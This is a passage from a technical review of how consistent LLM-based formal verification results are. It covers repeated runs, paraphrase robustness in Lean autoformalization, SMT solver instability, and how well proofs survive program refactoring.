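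A simpler method takes the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it gives a range of zero width when a system solves every task. For 30 successes in 30 tasks, the range is 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 88.6% to 100%.

The Wilson interval for a single run covers uncertainty from both the choice of benchmark tasks and the variation between attempts at the same task. In specification synthesis, the two together give a standard error of about 2.2 points. Separating them using the counts for each task gives about 1.6 points for run-to-run variation and about 1.5 for the choice of tasks. (They combine as squares, so they don't add up to 2.2.) Averaging four runs reduces the total to about 1.7 points, but more runs can't bring it below 1.5 because they don't add tasks.

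Enlarging the benchmark to 50,000 issues of the same kind would make the success rate very precise, but about 27% of the results would still change from one run to the next.

### Systems that solve nearly everything

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCo-Prover, a system that proves theorems about programs in Lean. It breaks a proof into smaller goals and decides which to give to cheap automatic methods and which to a language model. The theorem statements are fixed in advance.

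To test its stability, they ran it three times with Gemini-3.5-Flash on 30 problems, ten from each of three benchmarks. They report that it solved all 30, at an average total cost of $110.94. A prover that solves every problem solves the same set each time, so only its cost can vary. In specification synthesis, by contrast, about half the tasks changed between runs, but the prover's high success rate could explain much of the difference. Even if each attempt had a 1% chance of failing, all 90 attempts would succeed about 40% of the time.

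The 30 problems were also easier than the benchmarks they came from. On the full AlgoVeri benchmark, CoCo-Prover solved 62 of 77 problems with the same model. If ten of those 77 were chosen at random, all ten would be solved problems only about 10% of the time. Repeated runs are most likely to differ on the 15 problems it didn't solve and those it barely solved.

The stability test helps in judging the rest of the experiment, in which Yao and colleagues removed one component of CoCo-Prover at a time. The system solved 27 problems and cost 41.6% more without the component that proposes intermediate lemmas. It solved 29 without either the component that chooses the next step or the automatic methods. Run-to-run variation could easily explain the loss of one problem, but the loss of three is harder to explain that way.

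High success rates affect the SWE-PROOF results too. Two runs differed on only 3.1% of tasks when the model received a correct specification, compared with 5.8% when it had neither a specification nor a verifier. But the model solved 96.5% of tasks in the first case and 85.1% in the second, and runs have less room to differ when there are few failures. If every task were equally likely to be solved, two runs would differ on 6.8% of tasks at the higher success rate and 25.4% at the lower. The actual difference was 45% of the equal-chance figure with a specification and only 23% without one. Supplying the specification greatly reduced the number of failures but made the remaining ones less predictable.

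Specification synthesis scores 54% on the same scale. By this measure it is only slightly less consistent than fixing an issue when given a correct specification, although nearly nine times as many tasks changed result. Much of its instability reflects a success rate near 50%, where results can vary most.

### When only the totals are known

*Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM4IND, which proves statements about recursively defined functions and data, such as that multiplying natural numbers gives the same result in either order. An SMT solver often can't prove such a statement without intermediate lemmas, so a language model proposes some. The solver checks whether they are enough to prove the goal, and LLM4IND then tries to prove each lemma in the same way.

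They ran 706 tasks three times at each of four temperatures with a Qwen3 model.

| Temperature | Tasks solved in each run | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 520, 515, 521 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 514, 516, 519 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 525, 520, 517 | 8 |
| 1.3 | 527, 518, 522 | 9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that randomness has a minor effect on performance. That is true of the total number of tasks solved, but the totals don't show whether the same tasks succeeded each time. Two runs that each solve 520 of 706 tasks could have different results on as many as 372 of them.

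The number of tasks whose results differ between two runs can be estimated indirectly from the totals. If the tasks vary independently, a task with success probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Its result differs between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected number of differences is twice the variance. The average variance at the four temperatures is 13.3, which suggests that about 27 tasks, or 4%, differ between two runs. This estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 12 to 98. The same calculation on the four SWE-PROOF totals for specification synthesis gives 80 differing tasks, but the true average was 135.

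The design of LLM4IND helps explain its steadiness. The solver alone proves 293 of the 706 tasks, so the model has no influence on many of the successes. For the other tasks, the system can ask the model for lemmas up to six times per goal, using two prompts. One run is therefore a kind of pass@k. If each request had a 30% chance of producing useful lemmas, at least one of six independent requests would succeed 88% of the time. CoCo-Prover also retries within a run, and can spend up to $30 on a problem from these benchmarks.

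Small differences between versions of such a system are hard to interpret even with three runs. LLM4IND solved an average of 520.7 tasks with a filter that quickly discards bad lemmas and 513.7 without it. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter works, but the evidence is weak because the best run without the filter solved 518 tasks and the worst run with it solved 517. Their main comparison with other solvers uses 525, the highest of the three totals at that temperature. This doesn't change the conclusion of that comparison, since the best competing solver solved 343.

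### Scores that include repetition

*SEVERUS*, by Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026), uses repeated attempts to score coding agents on programs verified with Verus, a verifier for the Rust language. For each program or theorem, it creates a series of levels that remove more and more of the original proof. At the last level, the agent must complete the proof without any of the original supporting lemmas. *SEVERUS* searches for the highest level that the agent solves more than half the time. The agent gets up to three attempts at each level tested, and a majority vote decides whether the search moves higher or lower.

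This takes far fewer attempts than running every level several times, but each vote is imprecise. An agent with a 60% chance of solving a level solves it in at least two of three attempts only 65% of the time, so the search would often place that level on the wrong side.

The strongest agent solved the last level in 52 of 60 series but "reliably" solved only 35% of all levels. This gap comes from the way the score weights the series, not from erratic performance. An agent that solves the last level of a series gets credit for the whole series, so all the missing levels belong to the other eight series, which tend to be much longer. The longest series in the sample had several hundred levels.

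### Tests for a formal specification

A count of successes can also miss differences between outputs that are all correct. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 to turn requirements in ordinary language into tests for specifications in Alloy, a language for describing the structure of a system. A positive test is an example that the specification should allow, and a negative test is one that it should forbid.

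One requirement was that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5 wrote a valid positive test, in which a student is enrolled, and a valid negative test, in which a professor who is not a student is enrolled. These tests expose a faulty specification that requires every student to be enrolled in something, because it allows the professor's enrolment. They miss another faulty specification, which bars all professors from being enrolled. A person in this system can be both a professor and a student, so that specification forbids enrolments that the requirement allows. Cunha and Macedo report that barring professors was their own students' most common mistake on this requirement.

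A second run might produce a positive test in which the enrolled person is both a student and a professor, which would catch the mistake. Both runs would count as successes if researchers measured only whether the tests were valid, although only the second would reject the faulty specification. To detect the difference, researchers would have to run each set of tests against known wrong specifications and compare which ones it rejects. Cunha and Macedo have a collection of these from years of student exercises, including 161 distinct wrong answers for this requirement.

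## Experiments that reword the input

The repeated runs in the previous section all used the same prompt, but people seldom phrase a requirement the same way. One engineer may write "y must end up as twice n" and another "when the loop stops, y is double n". Rewording experiments test whether a model gives equivalent results for both. Nearly all use mathematical theorems, because public benchmarks already pair theorems in ordinary language with Lean versions. The two most common benchmarks are miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems.

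### How a rewording experiment works

Researchers reword a statement without changing its meaning, give both versions to the model and compare the outputs. The second version can come from fixed rules, a language model or an expert.

Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, wrote 60 substitution rules, such as replacing "if P then Q" with "whenever P, Q". The rules do not change formulas, so it is easy to see that the meaning stays the same. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, told two language models to rewrite the text more freely without changing any number, symbol or logical step. An automatic check found the same numbers and symbols in 96.4% of the rewritten texts and only formatting differences in the rest.

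Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, also used language models to reword the input, but from the formal statement instead of the original wording. They checked the results with a numerical score of sentence similarity. This is a weak test of meaning, since "x is at least 2" and "x is at most 2" would probably score as very similar.

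The simplest comparison checks whether each output compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed. To compare meanings, researchers often use BEq+, a test introduced in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024). As *AIProver* (2026) describes it, BEq+ takes two statements, A and B, and replaces their proofs with `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean treat a theorem as proved. It then tries to prove B from A with a fixed series of commands. The first searches for a known fact that proves B, the next applies A directly, and later ones use A's conclusion as an extra fact or match the two statements piece by piece. BEq+ then tries to prove A from B, and counts the statements as equivalent only if both proofs succeed. Its predecessor, BEq, also used a language model to write proof steps. *ITPEval* (2026) replaces that model with fixed commands so that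 the test adds no variation of its own.

BEq+ can reject equivalent statements and accept different ones. In the experiment by Feng, Lou and Sharma, OpenAI's o4-mini translated "there is an infinite number" of solutions using Lean's definition of an infinite set. For "there exists an infinite number", it wrote that the natural numbers map one-to-one into the solutions. The two translations are equivalent, but BEq+ found no proof. BEq+ can also accept two different claims when both are easy to prove. For example, "5 + 0 = 5" follows from "n + 0 = n for every n", and Lean can prove the general claim on its own, so BEq+ can prove each from the other. *AIProver* therefore rejects a match if Lean can prove either statement without the other. *SemantEq* (2026) likewise objects that proving each statement from the other doesn't show that they make the same claim if each has its own direct proof.

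A third method is to ask another language model whether the formal output matches the text. Gui and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. One of the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts on statements and 100 on proofs, and agreed with 94 and 90 of them, respectively.

A model may give two different outputs for the same wording, so a difference between the outputs for two wordings doesn't show that the wording caused it. Any experiment that rewords the input therefore needs a control in which the model receives the original wording again and the researchers score the repeated outputs in the same way as the reworded ones. The effect of the wording is the disagreement between original and reworded outputs in excess of the disagreement between original and repeated outputs.

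The table also includes two studies that reword formal statements: Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, and Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*

| Study | Who or what rewords | Check on meaning | Comparison | Original wording repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng, Lou and Sharma | Fixed rules | Design of the rules | BEq+ | 50 pairs of requests per OpenAI model |
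| Gui and colleagues | Two language models | Automatic check, 100 pairs read by hand | Compilation and a judging model | Eight outputs per input, for three of seven models |
| Moore and Shah | Two language models | Similarity score | Compilation and text overlap | None reported |
| Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues | Experts | Review by a second expert | Whether the prover finds a proof | None reported |
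| Olejniczak and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Lean proofs in both directions | Whether the prover finds a proof | 32 or 64 attempts per statement |

### Small changes of phrase

Feng, Lou and Sharma tested four OpenAI models and three open models with 7 billion parameters. For the OpenAI models, BEq+ found 19.1–49.5% of output pairs equivalent on ProofNet# (a version of ProofNet with 185 theorems) and 44.5–55.5% on miniF2F. They tested the open models only on ProofNet#, where the range was 19.8–55.6%.

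Most of the other pairs contained an output that didn't compile. On ProofNet#, the models often used names that don't exist in Lean's mathematical library. For example, o1 correctly wrote `IsSimpleGroup` when given "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", but wrote `SimpleGroup`, which Lean doesn't recognise, when given "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple". On miniF2F, malformed syntax was more common.

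These percentages overstate the effect of wording. A pair counts as inconsistent if either output fails to compile, so a pair that fails on both wordings lowers the score even though rewording made no difference. The paper's compilation figures suggest that this happened often. For GPT-5.4 on ProofNet#, they imply that the output compiled for 35 of the 299 original wordings, for 34 of the reworded ones, and for both wordings in 29 pairs. Rewording would then have changed whether the output compiled in only 11 pairs, while about 259 pairs failed both times.

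However, the compilation figures conflict with the main result. If only 29 pairs compiled both times, 49.5% of the 299 pairs could not have been equivalent under BEq+. The paper also compares 40 pairs from the same model and benchmark in which both outputs compiled, so the compilation figures are probably too low. The study is good evidence that small changes in wording can break a formalisation, but it does not show how often they do.

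The control has a similar problem. Each OpenAI model returned identical text for all 50 pairs of identical requests, and Feng, Lou and Sharma contrast this 100% agreement with the much lower agreement after rewording. But BEq+ would count even two identical statements as inconsistent if they were faulty, so the two percentages measure different things.

### Changes of style

Gui and colleagues gave seven models a theorem and its informal proof, and asked them to write both in Lean. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5, reworded the input, each producing a free paraphrase and a version in numbered steps. An output was fully correct if Lean accepted it and the judge found that both the statement and the proof matched the text. The table shows the percentage of fully correct outputs on miniF2F's 244 test problems for three of the seven models.

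| Model | Original | Free (Gemini) | Steps (Gemini) | Free (Qwen) | Steps (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2 | 21.7 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 22.5 |
| ProofBridge | 21.3 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 1.2 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 12.7 | 8.6 |

ProofBridge, a small model trained for this task, beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original wording but loses to it on all four paraphrases. Either model could therefore rank first on a benchmark that uses only one wording.

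Most of this movement may come from chance rather than style, because the models generated text partly at random and produced only one output per input. When Gui and colleagues generated eight outputs per input, two ProofBridge outputs for the same wording disagreed on correctness 18.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% for two different wordings, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Across the three models and two benchmarks tested this way, changing the style added between 0.2 and 1.7 points. The effect is small but probably real, since the 95% interval excluded zero in five of the six cases.

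The 18.4% figure also gives a rough estimate of how much the scores should vary by chance. If the problems vary independently, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the best and worst of five runs with the same wording would typically differ by about 4.5 points. ProofBridge's best and worst scores across the five styles differ by 3.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's differ by 5.3, which would be unremarkable if its runs vary as much as ProofBridge's, but the researchers didn't repeat its runs.

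DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three problems in the original wording and between 18 and 31 in the paraphrases, a difference that chance can't explain. The difference was mostly in whether Lean accepted the model's code. Lean accepted 5.7% of outputs for the original wording and 17–29% for the paraphrases, while the share of statements that the judge considered correct changed much less.

Paraphrasing also helped in some of the tests by Moore and Shah. On ProofNet, 37.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts compiled with the original wording, 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases and 47.2% with its own. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 9.7% to 7.3% with its own paraphrases and 7.0% with Claude's. The paraphrases came from the formal statements, so Claude may have improved because they spelled out assumptions or types that the original text left implicit, which made the statements easier to formalize.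 Without a repeat run of the original wording, it's unclear whether GPT-4o-mini's small decline was more than chance.

### Loud and silent failures

When Lean rejects a formalisation or the model finds no proof, the user knows that something went wrong (a loud failure). A silent failure, in which the model writes a different statement from the one intended and Lean accepts it, is more dangerous because the result looks like a success.

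Feng, Lou and Sharma give an example in which rewording the input changed the meaning of o3's output without causing an error. The theorem was that, for n > 1, the remainders after division by n do not form a group under multiplication. When the text began "Prove that", o3 wrote that no group structure exists on the remainders. When it began "We show that", o3 wrote that some remainder a has no b with a × b = 1. Feng, Lou and Sharma count the first version as correct because BEq+ matched it to the benchmark's reference statement. They count the second as too weak.

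The first version is false. In Lean, it means that no operation makes the remainders a group, but addition does. The second version is true, since 0 has no such b, and it explains why multiplication does not make them a group. The rewording improved the formalisation, but it looked like an error because the reference was faulty.

In this study, silent differences seem to have been much rarer than compilation failures. In a sample of 401 pairs where both outputs compiled, 266 had identical structure, and many of the others were close. Some of the differences were probably harmless, like the two ways of writing "infinite". However, the outputs were statements without proofs, so compiling showed only that they were well formed.

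The outputs in the study by Gui and colleagues did include proofs. The study doesn't report how many outputs Lean accepted with a wrong statement, but its totals put bounds on that number. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original miniF2F wording, the judge rejected 18.0% of the statements, so at most 18% of all outputs were silent failures, and there may have been none. On MATH-500, another set of competition-style problems, Lean accepted 39.8% of the outputs from the smallest model, Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, but the judge approved only 29.2% of its statements. If the judge was right, at least 10.6% of the outputs were silent failures, which is more than a quarter of those that Lean accepted.

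Filtering by compilation doesn't remove outputs that compile but are wrong. When Gui and colleagues generated eight ProofBridge outputs for each miniF2F input and kept the first that Lean accepted, the acceptance rate rose from 37.9% to 87.3%. The share of fully correct outputs also rose substantially, but disagreement between styles rose too, from 20.2% to 24.7%. Some of that increase is expected because the share of fully correct outputs moved closer to 50%.

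Gui and colleagues also tested whether models preserve a change that alters the meaning. They changed one number in the theorem statement, sometimes making the theorem false, and checked whether the new number appeared in the formal version. On miniF2F, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original number in 77.2% of the outputs the judge could classify, or about 58% of all outputs. It may have memorized the benchmark problem or inferred what the number should have been. Either way, it would look very consistent in a paraphrase experiment, because it would produce the original theorem whatever the wording. High agreement between wordings is therefore not enough to show that a model translates the text it is given.

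### Rewriting the formal statement

If the model only has to write the proof, researchers can reword the Lean statement itself. As long as the original and reworded statements are equivalent, failures are easy to detect, because the checker accepts only a proof of the statement it is given.

Experts reformulated 30 of the 321 problems in the *MathAdv* benchmark. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues counted how many of the 30 each system solved in only one version. Goedel-Prover-V2, the strongest system in the comparison, solved six only in the original form and none only in the new form. For GPT-5.4, the counts were two and one. Eleven of the 14 systems solved more originals than reformulations, and the other three solved equal numbers of each.

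The counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about any single system. Even if the two versions were equally difficult, a split of six to none would occur about 3% of the time, and the comparison included 14 systems. Their results are also not independent, since many of the systems are related and all were tested on the same 30 problems.

Some reformulations may also take more work to prove than the originals. One original problem describes a triangle as the set of all weighted averages of its three corners. The new version describes it as the smallest convex set that contains the corners. Both descriptions define the same set, but a prover given the second needs an extra theorem to reach the first.

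Olejniczak and colleagues explain why even a trivial rewrite can invalidate a Lean proof. Lean does not automatically treat n + 1 and 1 + n as the same expression. Suppose hypothesis h is n + 1 = m and the goal is m = n + 1. The proof `h.symm`, which swaps the two sides of h, is enough. If the goal is rewritten as m = 1 + n, Lean rejects this proof, and the prover must add a step that uses the commutativity of addition.

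To measure the effect, Olejniczak and colleagues built miniF2F-rw, which contains 5,726 rewrites of the 488 miniF2F problems. For example, one problem about positive whole numbers x uses the condition x² + 4x + 4 < 20, and a rewrite uses (x + 2)² < 20. Every rewrite comes with Lean proofs that it and the original imply each other. These proofs are a stricter test of equivalence than BEq+, because they derive each assumption of one version from the assumptions of the other, and then one conclusion from the other. Two unrelated easy theorems would therefore generally not pass.

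DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the original validation problems within eight attempts, but 71.1% on average when it received a randomly chosen rewrite of each. On the test problems, its success rate fell only from 61.7% to 59.7%. Olejniczak and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that the model relies on forms its developers used when selecting it. Models that reason before writing the proof were less sensitive to rewording. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B fell from 68.8% to 65.2% on the validation problems with one attempt, and from 83.2% to 82.2% with 32.

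The researchers ran many attempts at each statement, which serve as a control by showing how much results vary when the wording stays the same. In the most extreme examples, a prover failed all 64 attempts at the original statement and succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite. The researchers selected these examples, but chance would almost never produce such a result if the two statements were equally difficult.

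Their remedy is to divide the attempts among several rewrites. Suppose a prover has a 50% chance of proving a theorem in one form and no chance in another, and nobody knows which form is better. Eight attempts at one randomly chosen form succeed about 50% of the time overall. Four attempts at each form succeed 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of the time. In general, if N attempts are divided equally among K forms with success probabilities s₁ to s_K, the chance of at least one proof is

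1 − (1 − s₁)^(N/K) × … × (1 − s_K)^(N/K)

The effect of splitting attempts among several forms of a problem varied by prover and problem set. On a set of deliberately transformed inequality problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 45.5% with 64 attempts spread over eight forms, compared with 37.3% when all 64 used the given form. On the miniF2F test problems, the same method raised its score only from 66.8% to 67.6%, and Goedel-Prover-DPO's score fell from 59.0% to 57.1%. Goedel-Prover-DPO did better on the original forms than on most rewrites, so splitting the attempts left fewer for the originals.

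A bad rewrite can only waste proof attempts, because Lean checks the final proof against the original statement. Systems that formalise an ordinary-language requirement several times have no such check, so they have to compare the formalisations before answering.

### Few experiments on program verification

Comparable experiments on software are hard to find. The closest is *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), in which models write specifications for programs. The researchers tested three models on 1,794 variants of the programs, which were rewritten without changing what they do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to the rewriting, failing to produce a verifiable specification for 39.2% of the variants whose original program had received one.

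The rewriting may not have caused all of these failures. The 39.2% figure covers only programs for which the first attempt succeeded, and some of those would fail on a second attempt without any change. In the four runs of specification synthesis on Python issues described earlier, a task that succeeded in one run failed in another about 27% of the time, with identical prompts. The model and tasks were different, so the two figures can't simply be subtracted, but the 27% shows how often repetition alone can lead to failure. The 39.2% also excludes silent failures.

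This experiment changed the program, not the description of what it should do. A more direct test would be to rephrase a software requirement, have the model formalise each version several times, and use a solver to compare the resulting specifications, as described earlier for y = 2n and y ≥ n.

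## Experiments that keep the proof and change the checker or the program

Replaying a saved proof can fail even though it doesn't involve the language model, because the checker or the program that the proof is about may have changed since the proof was saved. Several groups have kept proofs fixed and changed either the checker or the program.

### How an SMT solver can lose a proof

Verifiers such as Dafny check a claim by sending a solver a query, which is a list of logical statements that includes the claim's negation. If the statements can't all be true, the claim holds. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that computes an upper bound, ub, for a list of numbers. Its loop invariant is that every element before position i is at most ub. To check that another pass through the loop preserves this, the query includes the statement that some element,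 at position j ≤ i, exceeds the new bound. If j < i, that contradicts the invariant. If j = i, it contradicts the way the pass computes the new bound.

The argument is short, but the solver has to find it. The invariant applies to infinitely many positions, and the full query is about 6,000 lines long because the verifier adds a large set of standard axioms. Solvers therefore use heuristics to decide what to try next. These heuristics typically break ties by the order in which declarations and statements appear in the query, according to *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024).

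Moving a function within the source file can change that order, and so can renaming a variable if the software that writes the query sorts symbols by name. Solvers also make some choices with random numbers, so changing the random seed can change those choices. Any of these changes can make the search much longer, so the solver may run out of time on a query that means the same as before.

*Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (Chen and Furia, 2018) gives an example in Boogie, an intermediate language that many verifiers use. Its five declarations introduce a function h with h(x) > y whenever x > y, an increasing list a, and a procedure that returns h(a[i+1]) and must return more than a[i]. The proof takes one step, since a[i+1] > a[i]. The order of declarations doesn't affect a Boogie program's meaning, but Boogie verified only 60 of the 120 possible orders. For the others, it warned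 that the postcondition might not hold.

The solver, Z3, was only partly responsible. Chen and Furia translated all 120 versions for Why3, another verifier that also used Z3, and every one verified, so the way Boogie wrote the queries also mattered. Chen and Furia then generated more than 87,000 equivalent variants of 135 verified programs, and 16 of the programs had at least one variant that failed.

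A language model that writes the same helper lemmas in a different order may therefore get a different verdict. In an experiment with repeated runs, this would look like variation in the model's ability.

### How often verdicts change

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured instability in 17,043 queries from six verified software projects, written with Dafny and two other verification tools. They changed each query in three ways that preserve its meaning: shuffling its statements, renaming its symbols and changing the solver's seed. For each method they ran 60 variants, each with a 60-second limit.

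A query counts as stable if at least 95% of all possible variants would succeed, unsolvable if fewer than 5% would, and unstable in between. Zhou and colleagues use statistical tests to determine which category the sample supports. Sixty variants are enough because a query with a true success rate of 95% would pass all 60 only 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% of the time. If the three methods put a query in different categories, it counts as unstable. Zhou and colleagues don't call a query unstable if its successful variants take 48 seconds or more on average, since a slightly longer time limit might remove the failures.

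With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The share was highest in a security program written in Dafny, at 5.0%, and only 0.5% in a partial reimplementation that used a more restricted logic. It was even lower in a project whose developers had put considerable manual effort into stability.

These percentages understate the risk for a whole program, which verifies only if all its queries succeed. If a random 2.6% of queries were unstable, a program with 20 queries would have a 41% chance of containing at least one unstable query. The queries also came from finished projects, whose developers had probably already fixed the most troublesome proofs.

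Dafny and the F* verifier originally tested for instability by changing only the seed, which misses many cases. Of the unstable queries in the Dafny security program, 36.9% showed up only under shuffling and 3.9% only under new seeds. When Zhou and colleagues extended the time limit to 150 seconds in two projects, the share of unstable queries stayed about the same.

Zhou and colleagues' results on solver versions bear most directly on replay. Between two releases of Z3 less than a year apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. They searched the 1,453 changes made between the releases and traced 192 of the 285 to two of them. Both were small edits to how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement. Z3's developers had independently identified the same two edits and later corrected the problem. A Dafny proof saved without a record of its solver version may therefore fail on replay even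 though nothing is wrong with it.

The time limit can also affect the result, because a slower computer does less work in 60 seconds. Some solvers can limit the number of computational steps instead, which is more consistent across machines. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the step count often covers only part of the work and isn't comparable between solver versions.

Success rates don't show how close a successful query came to failing. Amrollahi and colleagues instead measured the spread of penalised running times, which count a failed variant as taking twice the time limit. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, object that nobody knows how long the failed variants would have taken, and that slow queries naturally have a larger spread. They prefer the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.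 Two variants that take 1 and 3 seconds have the same standard deviation as two that take 101 and 103, but the first pair's coefficient is 0.5 and the second's is about 0.01.

Evans and colleagues ran 60,000 shuffled queries on Z3 and another solver, cvc5, with a limit of 20 minutes. Some came from ESBMC, the bounded model checker described earlier. Z3 was unstable on 8% of a random sample of the ESBMC queries and on 29% of a sample of queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them. Among queries whose variants all finished, the running times of slower queries also varied more relative to their mean.

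The coefficient works only when every variant finishes, so Evans and colleagues use the success rate for the other queries. Their measure of whether a verdict can change is therefore close to Mariposa's. The coefficient is more useful as a warning that a query that always succeeds within 20 minutes may still fail under a shorter limit.

### Making solvers steadier

One remedy is to rewrite every query into a standard form before it reaches the solver. Amrollahi and colleagues' program first sorts the query's statements by structure, ignoring names. For example, it encodes x + y < y × y as "@1 + @2 < @2 × @2" and y + x < y × v as "@1 + @2 < @1 × @3". The second statement goes first because the patterns first differ right after the "<", and @1 sorts before @2. The program then renames all symbols in order and sorts again.

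If equivalent queries were all converted to the same standard form, the solver would receive the same input for each of them. Amrollahi and colleagues prove that computing such a form is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem with no known efficient general solution. Their program therefore only approximates a standard form. It handles shuffling and renaming but not, for instance, a + b rewritten as b + a. They report that it made running times less variable with little overhead. It can't help when the solver itself changes, and the solver can be consistently slow on a standard form, but many users they interviewed said they would accept slower solving for stability.

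Another remedy is to remove statements that the proof doesn't need. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, attributes 78% of the instability in existing sets of verification queries to irrelevant context. Their filter, SHAKE, reduced instability by 29% on Z3 and 41% on cvc5. This may matter for language models, because Faria and colleagues found that they can leave many unnecessary helper statements in their proofs. These instability studies didn't use model-written proofs, so it is unknown whether the extra statements make such proofs less stable.

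Researchers disagree about how much of the instability is avoidable. Amrollahi and colleagues link it to the difficulty of searching a space that can grow exponentially, where a small change in direction can have a very large effect. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* that much of the instability in today's verifiers comes from engineering problems that developers could fix. The two small edits to Z3 support this view, at least for that jump in instability, and so does Why3's success on all 120 versions of the Boogie program. Neither example shows that the remaining instability has equally simple causes.

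Shah and colleagues wrote Sundance, a solver with about 13,600 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for Z3. It has fewer heuristics, which should make its failures easier to understand, but they mainly report how many queries it solves rather than how stable it is. Sundance solved 90.2% of new queries from Verus within a minute, while Z3 solved 97.7% when it also had to produce proofs.

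Sundance's main advantage for replay is that it writes a proof whenever it finds that a query's statements can't all be true. Another program can check this proof without repeating the search, much as verification competitions check the witnesses that tools submit. If a team saves the proof with the Dafny or Verus file, it doesn't need a later solver to find the proof again, as long as the program stays the same.

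### Changing the program under a proof

Developers often refactor code, reorganising it without changing what it does, and a proof that refers to the old code may fail on the new version. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured this with RefactorProof, a set of 458 refactored programs. They started from 185 tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark of small programs with specifications, and applied five kinds of automatic rewriting. They kept a rewritten program only if Lean could prove that it gives the same output as the original for every input. They then checked the old proof, unchanged, against the new program and the original specification.

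The table shows how often proofs survived. The reference proofs, which VERINA's developers wrote by hand, cover 46 tasks. Each of the three models solved 26 to 31 tasks, with up to five attempts per task.

| Refactoring | Variants | Reference proofs | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the result before returning it | 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
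| Move the whole body into a helper function | 178 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Swap operands, as in a + b to b + a | 50 | 18.2% | 54.5% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Negate a condition and swap its branches | 32 | 66.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Move the "else" branch into a helper | 18 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| All | 458 | 47.9% | 59.3% | 64.6% | 64.5% |

The first refactoring never breaks a proof, which inflates the overall survival rates. Without it, survival falls to 11.5% for the reference proofs and 32–44% for the models' proofs.

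The columns cover different tasks, so Mandiga and Li also compared each model with the reference proofs on the 21 to 25 tasks for which both had a proof. The models' proofs survived 15.6 to 20.3 percentage points more often. However, the programs were short and simple, and the reference proofs weren't written to be durable, so the comparison is weak evidence of how models and human experts compare in general. Each model also solved at most 16.4% of all the tasks, which left no proof to maintain for the rest.

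An example shows why the proofs fail. Suppose f(n) returns n mod 10, and a developer moves that calculation into a helper g, so that f(n) now calls g(n). A proof that replaces f(n) with its definition and relies on the result being n mod 10 now fails, because the result is g(n). A proof that begins by stating that f(n) = n mod 10, and has Lean confirm it by working out both sides, still succeeds because Lean works through g automatically. Proofs that began this way still passed after the helper refactorings in all 6 tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other proofs.

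The same step can fail when the developer swaps operands or negates a condition, because the two sides are then no longer the same by definition. It survived in none of three such tasks, while proofs that let Lean simplify the program first survived in 17 of 19. The results suggest that no single style of proof is best for every change, but the numbers are small, and Mandiga and Li looked for these patterns only after seeing the results.

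### Which proof to keep

Mandiga and Li sampled each model five times per task, so they could compare several proofs of the same specification. Lean had accepted all of these proofs for the original program.

For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 26 tasks had two or more valid proofs, and in 54% of these tasks, some proofs survived a refactoring that broke others. The figure was 56% of 25 tasks for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and 71% of 24 for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. When the refactoring moved code into a helper, the survival rates of a task's best and worst proofs differed by 36 to 54 percentage points on average. Most tasks had only a few refactored versions, so these gaps are rough estimates, but it is clear that some proofs survived changes that others did not. Two runs can therefore both produce verified proofs that will need different amounts of repair when the program changes.

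Most systems keep the first proof that passes. Keeping the shortest instead isn't reliably better. It increased the advantage over the reference proofs for both Goedel models but reduced it for DeepSeek's.

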